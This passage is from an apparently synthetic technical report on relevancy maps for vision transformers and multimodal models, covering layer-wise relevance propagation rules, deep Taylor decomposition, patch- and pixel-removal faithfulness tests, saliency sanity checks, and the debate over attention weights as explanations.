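# Relevancy maps for vision transformers and the patch-removal test of their faithfulness

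## Image patches, tokens and what a relevancy map claims

A relevancy map is a heatmap laid over an image. It gives each small square of the image a number for how much that square contributed to one output of a neural network, such as the score for "dog". Researchers use these maps to debug image models and to find out whether a model recognised the dog by its head or by the lawn behind it. This report covers maps for transformers, an architecture first used for machine translation and now also used to process images and answer questions about them. The meaning of a relevancy map depends on how the transformer processes the image.

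### One image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT), making as few changes as possible to the existing language transformer. A language transformer takes in a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that each represent a word or part of a word. The vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each square as a word.

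A vision transformer divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on images of 224×224 pixels. At that resolution, ViT-Base with patches of 16×16 pixels divides an image into 196 patches, in a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. The model arranges these numbers in a single vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch embedding. The embedding's length, which in ViT-Base is also 768 by coincidence, stays the same through all later layers.

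The patch size limits how fine a map can be, because the map gives each patch a single value. A model with 32-pixel patches divides a 224×224-pixel image into 49 patches, while a model with 14-pixel patches divides it into 256.

Every patch goes through the same matrix, so its embedding doesn't record where in the image it came from. Before the first layer, the model therefore adds a learned vector to each embedding, a different one for each position. These position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, patches close together had similar position embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. The model also adds a [CLS] ("class") token at the start of the sequence, which brings the length to 197 tokens. This token corresponds to no part of the image, and its starting vector is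 the same for every image.

The tokens then pass through twelve layers of the same design. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token separately.

In self-attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, token $i$ included, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $D_h$. It then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

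$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the values supply the content that passes from one token to another.

Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations in parallel. Each operation, called a "head", has its own matrices and works with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the twelve results end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix. For each image, a head produces a 197×197 table of attention weights, so the model's 144 heads produce about 5.6 million weights in total. Reducing these to 196 numbers is a large part of the problem of making a relevancy map.

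The output of the attention step does not replace the token's old vector. The layer adds the two together, and it does the same after the MLP. If $z$ is the set of token vectors that enters a layer, then

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA stands for self-attention with all its heads and LN for layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard mean and spread. The added terms $z$ and $z'$ are the skip connections. Because of them, the original patch embedding has a direct path to the last layer, and each layer only adds to it.

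After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, not the 196 patch vectors. It normalises the [CLS] vector once more and passes it through a final linear layer, which outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, outputs 1,000 logits and predicts the class with the largest. Any information it uses from the photograph has therefore reached [CLS] through attention in one or more of the twelve layers.

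By that stage a token no longer represents a single patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. After a few layers, the token that began as the top left patch may hold information from anywhere in the image. A relevancy map assigns numbers to squares of the input image, so it has to undo this mixing.

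### The target score in models that combine images and text

Every relevancy map explains one number, the target score. For an ImageNet classifier, this is the logit of whichever class the person making the map chooses. A photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for the dog logit and another for the cat logit, and the two need not look alike. Models that handle text as well as images produce other kinds of output, and their target score depends on the model's design.

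**Separate encoders.** *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. The image encoder can be a vision transformer very close to the one above. The text encoder is also a transformer, and its final vector at the end-of-text marker is used as the summary of the caption. A learned matrix projects each summary into a shared space, and the model scales both to length one. Their dot product is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowered it for every other image-text combination.

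In CLIP, the target score is the cosine similarity between one image and one text. Image tokens and text tokens never attend to each other, and the image and text embeddings are combined only in the final dot product. The map over the image still changes with the text, because a different caption gives a different direction in the shared space to compare the image with.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user compares it with a list of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and a softmax over the similarities gives each label a probability. The probability for "dog" depends on which other labels are on the list, but the image's similarity to the "dog" caption does not, so a relevancy map for the probability may differ from one for the similarity.

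**Joint encoders with a fixed list of answers.** Two models from 2019 mix image and text much earlier. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) puts the words of a question and the tokens of an image into a single sequence and applies self-attention to all of them. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) first processes the two separately, with nine layers for the words and five for the image. Five further layers then add cross-attention, in which the queries come from one side and the keys and values from the other.

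Both models take in boxes instead of patches. An object detector finds boxes that probably contain an object, and each box becomes one image token. LXMERT keeps exactly 36 boxes per image. A relevance score for these models therefore applies to a whole box, and boxes vary in size and can overlap.

Both models treat question answering as classification. VisualBERT's classes are the 3,129 most frequent answers in VQA 2.0, a dataset of over a million questions about photographs. LXMERT's output comes from a [CLS] token in front of the question. For pre-training, Tan and Bansal listed 9,500 candidate answers, which cover roughly 90% of the questions in their three datasets. The target score is the logit of one answer on the list.

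The words of the question also receive relevance, and their share can be large. Tan and Bansal list a language-only system that reaches 44.3% accuracy on VQA without access to the image, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. A map over the image boxes alone leaves out the question's contribution to the answer.

**Language models that take in image tokens.** More recent systems write their answers freely. Liu, Li and colleagues built an early one, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It combines a vision encoder, a shallow projector and a language model, a design that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as a minimal template. LLaVA runs the image through CLIP's vision transformer and keeps the vector for each patch. In the original version, a single learned matrix converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then receives these visual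 tokens in the same sequence as the words of the user's question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its patch vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

The answer comes out one token at a time. Each token has a probability that depends on the image $X_v$, the instruction $X_q$ and the part of the answer already written, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

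$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid X_v, X_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The target score can be one term of this sum, which is the log-probability of a single answer token, or the sum over a phrase or the whole answer. For example, LLaVA's training data includes an answer stating that the image features a black sport utility vehicle. The word "black" probably depends heavily on the pixels of the car, while the "of" in a stock phrase probably depends almost entirely on the words before it. A map for the full sentence combines the dependencies of all its words.

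In these models the patches and the visual tokens need not match one to one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3, for example, cuts an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels, and the model then averages neighbouring patch vectors into 256 visual tokens. Each visual token stands for a block of 56×56 pixels, so a map over the visual tokens has a 16×16 grid, while a map over the patches would have a 64×64 grid.

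Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. It also adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Because image information enters the language model at several depths, a method that follows only the input tokens would miss some of it.

The two kinds of map also differ because a visual token has already mixed with others in the vision encoder, so its relevance is not quite the relevance of the pixels at that spot. To find the relevance of the pixels, the calculation has to continue through the encoder.

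### What the map asserts

For the photograph of 224×224 pixels, a relevancy map consists of 196 numbers and the target score they refer to. In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) say that for CLIP, the score of each patch or word should reflect its impact on the similarity, so that the most influential tokens receive the highest scores. At the least, a higher score is meant to show that a patch mattered more to this model's output for this image than a patch with a lower score. Some methods also divide up the target score, so that the 196 numbers add up to it, and some allow negative relevance for patches that lowered the score.

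A relevancy map applies only to one output for one image, and does not show what the model would do with other images. It shows which parts of the image mattered to that output, but not which of their features did. If the map is bright over a dog's ear, for example, the model may have responded to the ear's shape, colour or texture.

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf distinguish class-dependent maps, which differ from label to label, from class-agnostic maps, which depend only on the input and the model. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, a class-agnostic method gives the same map for both labels. The map may show where the model gathered information, but it cannot explain why the dog logit was high.

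It is also easy to read too much into a heatmap's brightness. Researchers often divide all the scores by the largest before display, as Paiss and colleagues do in one of their procedures, so the top patch is equally bright whether the image contributed a great deal to the output or hardly anything.

A relevancy map is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. People tend to judge maps by plausibility because they can see the image but not the computation. If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, a heatmap that highlights the dog is convincing. But the model may have learned that dogs appear on lawns and relied on the grass. In that case the convincing map is unfaithful, and a faithful one would highlight the grass and look wrong.

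A faithful relevancy map can differ from what a person would expect, as an image-editing example from Paiss and colleagues shows. An earlier system altered a portrait step by step to raise its CLIP similarity with the text "A person with purple hair". The edit also changed the colour of the person's shirt and of the background, presumably because purple there raised the score too. If so, a faithful map of the edited portrait would have to give the shirt some relevance, though anyone who read the caption would look for it on the hair.

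The two properties call for different measurements. Chefer and colleagues compare maps with hand-drawn object outlines from the MSCOCO photo collection. Agreement with an outline shows that the map finds the object. It is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model relied on the object, and whether it did is often what we are trying to find out.

The other approach removes patches and runs the model again on those that remain. If the map is faithful, the output should hardly change when removal starts with the least relevant patches, and it should change quickly when removal starts with the most relevant ones.

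## Relevance propagation and pixel removal in convolutional networks, 2015–2020

Researchers developed relevancy maps and removal tests before the vision transformer existed, for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies values from a small area of the layer below by learned weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In most of these networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. These networks do not divide images into patches, so the early maps score individual pixels.

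The simplest map uses the gradient of the class score, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, argued that a map should instead show which parts of a photograph already count as evidence for a class, such as "car". The gradient only shows which changes to the photograph would raise or lower the network's "car" score.

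### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the input pixels, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP runs the network forward once and stores every activation. It then sets the output neuron's relevance to the target score, here the class logit. It divides this relevance among the neurons that feed into the output neuron, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. A neuron that feeds into several others receives a share from each of them.

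The relevance should sum to the same total at every layer, a property called conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the target score, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. Positive relevance represents evidence for the class, and negative relevance represents evidence against it.

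Conservation alone doesn't make a map informative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two useless maps that satisfy conservation. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, whatever the image, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. The method's value therefore depends on how it divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs.

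Bach and colleagues based the division on what each input contributed in the forward run. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, then it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$. Its share of $j$'s relevance is its share of the sum of contributions. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, that sum is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The ε rule therefore adds a constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

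$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_h z_{hj}\right)}\, R_j$$

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance, so conservation holds only approximately, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it. Biases can also absorb relevance, because they are part of a neuron's sum but don't correspond to any pixels. On a network trained on ImageNet, Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 and found that the larger value gave coarser maps with less negative relevance.

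The z+ rule counts only positive contributions. If $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight when it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^+ = a_i w_{ij}^+$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+}\, R_j$$

The γ rule lies between the two. It came later: *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) credits it to a 2019 text by Montavon and colleagues. It keeps the negative contributions but increases the positive ones by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. In a survey of explanation methods, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the rule has this form:

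$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h\,(w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)}\, R_j$$

With γ = 0 it is the ε rule without the constant, and as γ grows without limit it becomes the z+ rule.

A single neuron illustrates how much the rules can differ. Suppose it has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −0.5, and no bias. The inputs contribute 2 and −0.5, so the output is 1.5, and we set the neuron's relevance to 1.5 too.

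- With ε near 0, the ε rule gives the inputs relevance 2 and −0.5, the same as their contributions.
- The z+ rule gives 1.5 and 0, because only the first input made a positive contribution.
- The γ rule with γ = 0.25 raises the first contribution to 2.5, which makes the sum 2. The first input receives 2.5/2 of the relevance and the second −0.5/2, or 1.875 and −0.375.

Both pairs add up to 1.5, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. The ε rule assigns the second input negative relevance, while the z+ rule assigns it zero relevance.

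Setting each input to zero in turn gives another answer. Without the first input, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by 1.5. Without the second input, the output rises by 0.5. The effects of removal, 1.5 and −0.5, agree with the z+ rule on the first input and with the ε rule on the second, but they add up to 1, while the output is 1.5.

Bach and colleagues also proposed an αβ rule, which normalizes positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by constants α and β that sum to one. They used α = 2 and β = −1, which would give the example neuron's inputs relevances of 3 and −1.5. The z+ rule is the special case α = 1, β = 0.

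### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2015 the choice among these rules was largely a matter of what seemed to work. Montavon and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the inventors of LRP, looked for a derivation. They started from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slope there. As the chosen point they took a root, meaning an input for which the function is zero. For a "building" detector, the root could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of pixel $p$ is then the slope at the root $\tilde{x}$, multiplied by the difference between the real pixel and the root's pixel:

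$$R_p(x) = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Finding a good root for a whole network takes a lot of computation, and the terms that the approximation omits can be large. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. A neuron's output, when positive, is a weighted sum, so its roots are easy to compute and the approximation is exact between the root and the input.

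Each choice of root leads to a different rule. For the example neuron, the sum is zero whenever the first input is half the second. Four such points give four different divisions of the same 1.5:

| Root | Input (2, 1) minus root | Relevance | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −0.5) | ε, with ε near 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | z+ |
| (0.125, 0.25) | (1.875, 0.75) | (1.875, −0.375) | γ = 0.25 |
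| (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, −0.6) | (1.2, 0.3) | w² |

The w² rule divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their squared weights. It uses the root closest to the real input, but it gives positive relevance even to an input that lowered the output.

Montavon and colleagues chose the z+ rule for the upper layers. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so they wanted a root without negative values, and the z+ rule always gives one. Its root leaves inputs with negative weights unchanged and shrinks the others until the sum reaches zero. They also required that no pixel receive negative relevance, which amounts to assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class. The root (0, 0) has no negative values either, so avoiding negative values is a reason to prefer z+ to the ε rule only if one also requires non-negative relevance or a nearby root.

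The derivation is also less exact for a deep network than for one neuron, because a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its own activation. Montavon and colleagues treated the contribution of those layers as a constant, arguing that it changes only weakly with the neuron's inputs. Their theory excludes positive biases, which they handled in practice as extra neurons that could absorb relevance.

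In one experiment, Montavon and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits. The target output was 100 if the pair included a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The pixel relevances added up to the output, as the theory predicted, but gradient maps gave considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. The team then applied the method to two large ImageNet classifiers, using the z+ rule in every layer but the lowest. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the wheels of a motorbike. These results are plausible, but the team ran no removal test in that work to check whether the classifiers had relied on those parts.

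Later users of LRP often applied different rules at different depths of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such combinations as empirically more faithful than any single rule. It also warns that under some rules, an input that does not affect the output can still receive relevance.

For example, suppose a small network outputs $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy input $x_1$ and $h_3$ copies input $x_2$. The output doesn't depend on $x_1$, because its two copies cancel. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The z+ rule ignores the negative contribution of $h_2$ and divides this output equally between $h_1$ and $h_3$, so $x_1$ receives half of the relevance. The ε rule assigns 1 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$, so $x_1$ correctly receives zero.

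All of these rules rely on a neuron being a weighted sum of its inputs, and they are difficult to apply to a transformer's attention and skip connections.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Bach and colleagues had already checked their maps with a removal test on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels from −1 to 1 and removed a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which swapped black and white. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they began with the pixels of highest relevance, but only slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

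Some of the most relevant pixels were blank. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, and flipping the most relevant blank pixels made the network classify images of a 3 as an 8. Comparing the map with the digit's outline would have counted those pixels as errors.

A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, so Samek and colleagues replaced small regions with random colours. Their procedure, region perturbation, works as follows:

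1. Divide the image into regions of 9×9 pixels and rank them by relevance, with the highest first.
2. Replace the pixels of the top region with colours drawn at random.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
4. Continue with the next region, up to 100 regions, which cover 15.7% of the image.

This is a most-relevant-first test. Samek and colleagues summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

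$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger AOPC means that the score fell sooner and further.

They tested a scene classifier on two photograph collections and an ImageNet classifier on a third, using 5,040 images from each, and repeated the random replacement ten times. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backwards through the network's filters and drops negative values, came second. Gradient maps did worst, and on the SUN397 scene photographs they scored below a random ranking of the regions.

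LRP maps also compressed into smaller JPEG files, at 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 18 to 20 for deconvolution maps and 22 to 25 for gradient maps. A small file indicates that a map has little noise, but it is not evidence that the map is faithful.

Five people worked on both LRP and this test. They argued that the test doesn't inherently favor LRP, because it uses only the order of the regions, not conservation. That seems right, and they also kept the LRP settings from the earlier work instead of tuning them. But the test stops after 15.7% of the image, so it provides little evidence of how well a map ranks the rest.

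In an appendix, Samek and colleagues added the least-relevant-first test, in which the score should stay stable if the map is good. They measured the area between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves and used it to compare four ways of replacing pixels on SUN397. Blurring a region removed too little, since the network could still classify the image from what was left. Filling it with the average colour for that position also lowered the score only gradually. Two kinds of random colours produced a much larger gap between the curves. The result of a removal test therefore depends on the replacement as well as on the map. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels must be replaced, whereas a transformer can run with some of its tokens missing.

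*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that cover the whole image. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, most relevant first, a fixed number at a time, and the network computes the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a higher AUC is better, because with a good map the class probability should rise after only a few pixels are restored.

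Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred canvas because, on a plain grey one, the sharp edges of an oval group of pixels might have made it look like a balloon to the classifier. A blurred canvas avoids such edges. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

Petsiuk and colleagues used these tests to evaluate their own mapping method, also called RISE, which needs no access to the inside of the network. It applies thousands of random masks to separate copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gave the class on that copy. A pixel scores highly if the probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Each mask starts as a 7×7 grid of random zeros and ones, which the method enlarges smoothly to 224×224 pixels. They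 used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for the older VGG16 network.

Petsiuk et al. compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet. The sliding-window method covers one 64×64 square of the image at a time and measures the effect on the class score. LIME hides random groups of image segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by the gradient of the class score.

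| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

RISE had the best value in every column, though its lead on deletion was small. It had an advantage because it makes its maps by darkening parts of the image and measuring the class probability, which is close to what the deletion test does. The comparison did not include LRP.

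For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues wrote, "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But the AUC doesn't show why the class probability fell. Removing pixels may have taken away the evidence for the class, or it may have left an image with blacked-out areas, unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much accuracy can fall because altered images differ from the training images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. When they trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed for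 classification therefore remained in the altered photographs, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

Their solution was a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each mapping method, they computed a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaced the most relevant 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks on each altered dataset. If the maps had found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly, and in any case worse than networks trained after random removal. An edge-detecting filter served as a further control, since it does not use the classifier. The experiment used 540 altered datasets, made from ImageNet and from collections of bird and food photographs.

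Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, all widely used, did no better than random removal. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, and integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants of it did far better than random removal. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they cautioned against applying their results to methods they left out.

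To show why retraining matters, they also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the order had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

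The example can also be used to argue against ROAR. All 16 inputs shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model like the one Hooker and colleagues used will normally use the uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the informative ones. If theirs did, it relied on the uninformative inputs, and the early fall in accuracy reflected that reliance. A retrained model cancels the noise in another way. A faithfulness test should measure which inputs the existing model uses, but ROAR measures which inputs a new model needs.

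The same problem can arise with photographs. Suppose again that a classifier relies on the lawn to recognise dogs. A faithful map highlights the lawn, so ROAR removes it from every image. The new networks learn to recognise the dogs themselves and remain accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluated network is not the one the maps came from. They argued that a drop in accuracy is still strong evidence that the removed pixels mattered, which leaves the absence of a drop harder to interpret.

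Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map marks a dog precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which may be enough to identify the class. The map would then score worse than a vaguer one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias linked to how blurry the maps are.

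### Randomised weights and the reply

Another doubt was whether the maps reflect what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this principle to design two checks that don't require removing pixels. The first destroys what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and moving towards the input. The map should then change noticeably. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. This network can't learn a real connection between image and class, so its maps should no longer pick out the features that identify the object.

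Several methods failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the results for a photograph of a bird. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps changed a great deal as the weights became random. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input became noisier, but the bird's outline stayed visible. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that in the check with shuffled labels, many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, although the network did no better than chance. Only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detection, which produces a recognisable drawing of an object without any trained model.

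The result for gradient times input matters for LRP, because the ε rule with ε near 0 gives the same map in a ReLU network. To see why, suppose that the relevance of each neuron $j$ in one layer is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. An active neuron's activation equals its sum, bias included, so it cancels against the denominator of the rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = a_i g_i$$

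The last step is ordinary backpropagation of the gradient, so the relation holds through every layer down to the pixels. The pixel values are therefore a factor in the map whatever the weights are, which explains why the bird's outline remains visible.

The z+ rule has a more serious problem, which Leon Sixt and colleagues described in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Many maps depend very little on the later layers of a network, or even on the class, because the methods that produce them repeatedly divide relevance into positive shares. Imagine a network with two neurons in every layer, in which each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. For the class "dog", all the relevance starts on the left neuron. The split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. For "cat", the relevance starts on the right neuron,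 and the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. The two maps are now nearly identical and retain almost nothing of what the upper layers contributed to the difference between dog and cat.

Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% of its relevance to the one below it and −50% to the other, relevance still adds up to 100%, but the split for "dog" becomes 150 and −50, then 250 and −150, so the difference between the classes grows from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues found that the problem, which they call convergence, can arise only in methods that modify the backward pass, not in those based on the true gradient. They introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure how quickly it sets in. Earlier researchers had noticed that the resulting maps hardly differ between classes and had proposed remedies, but they had not identified the cause.

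This weakens the case for deep Taylor decomposition considerably. Its requirement that no relevance be negative makes maps easy to read but also leads to convergence. A z+ map can satisfy conservation exactly and still be almost useless for explaining why the network chose "dog" over "cat". It may also do well in a removal test, since removing the main object in a photograph lowers the score of almost any class that fits that object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes the more modest reading that such maps represent the input information a decision used and do not score the inputs.

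Alexander Binder, one of the inventors of LRP, and colleagues replied to the randomisation check in 2022, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They had noticed that the check ranked methods differently from removal tests, and gave two reasons to distrust its ranking. First, the check scores a map by how much it changes, so a map of pure noise, different every time, scores very well. Second, randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact at first, so a feature that responded strongly to the bird still does, and it is likely to contribute a lot to the output even through random weights. A faithful map of the partly randomised network should therefore still resemble the old one to some extent.

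The reply is a convincing argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change. It doesn't address the convergence criticism, which is that a z+ map depends little on the class in a fully trained network.

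## From attention maps to relevance in vision transformers, 2020–2021

A convolutional network needs extra computation to produce a relevancy map, but a transformer computes attention weights that resemble one every time it runs. The weights in a row are positive and sum to one, so they look like scores for how important each token was. The simplest such map for a vision transformer, called raw attention, takes the [CLS] token's row in the last layer, averages it over the heads and lays the 196 patch weights on the image grid.

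### Attention weights as explanations

Language researchers had read attention weights in this way for several years when Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. In these models, a single attention layer weights the word vectors before the final classification. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

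Neither condition held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single word is removed, was about 0.3. In one negative review, the word "waste" received much of the attention. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

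The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the problem comes from mixing information between words. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" already holds information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on it need not mean that the word itself mattered. A transformer repeats this mixing between tokens in every layer.

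In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so 179 weights produce a single output number, and unsurprisingly, many combinations give the same result. On this view, attention weights offer one of several possible explanations, and the existence of others doesn't refute it.

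Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the trained weights contain useful information. They built a classifier that processes each word in isolation and uses word weights fixed in advance. When the classifier had to identify patients with diabetes from hospital notes, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with weights from a trained attention layer. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The same pattern appeared in two sets of film reviews, but on a fourth task, on anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

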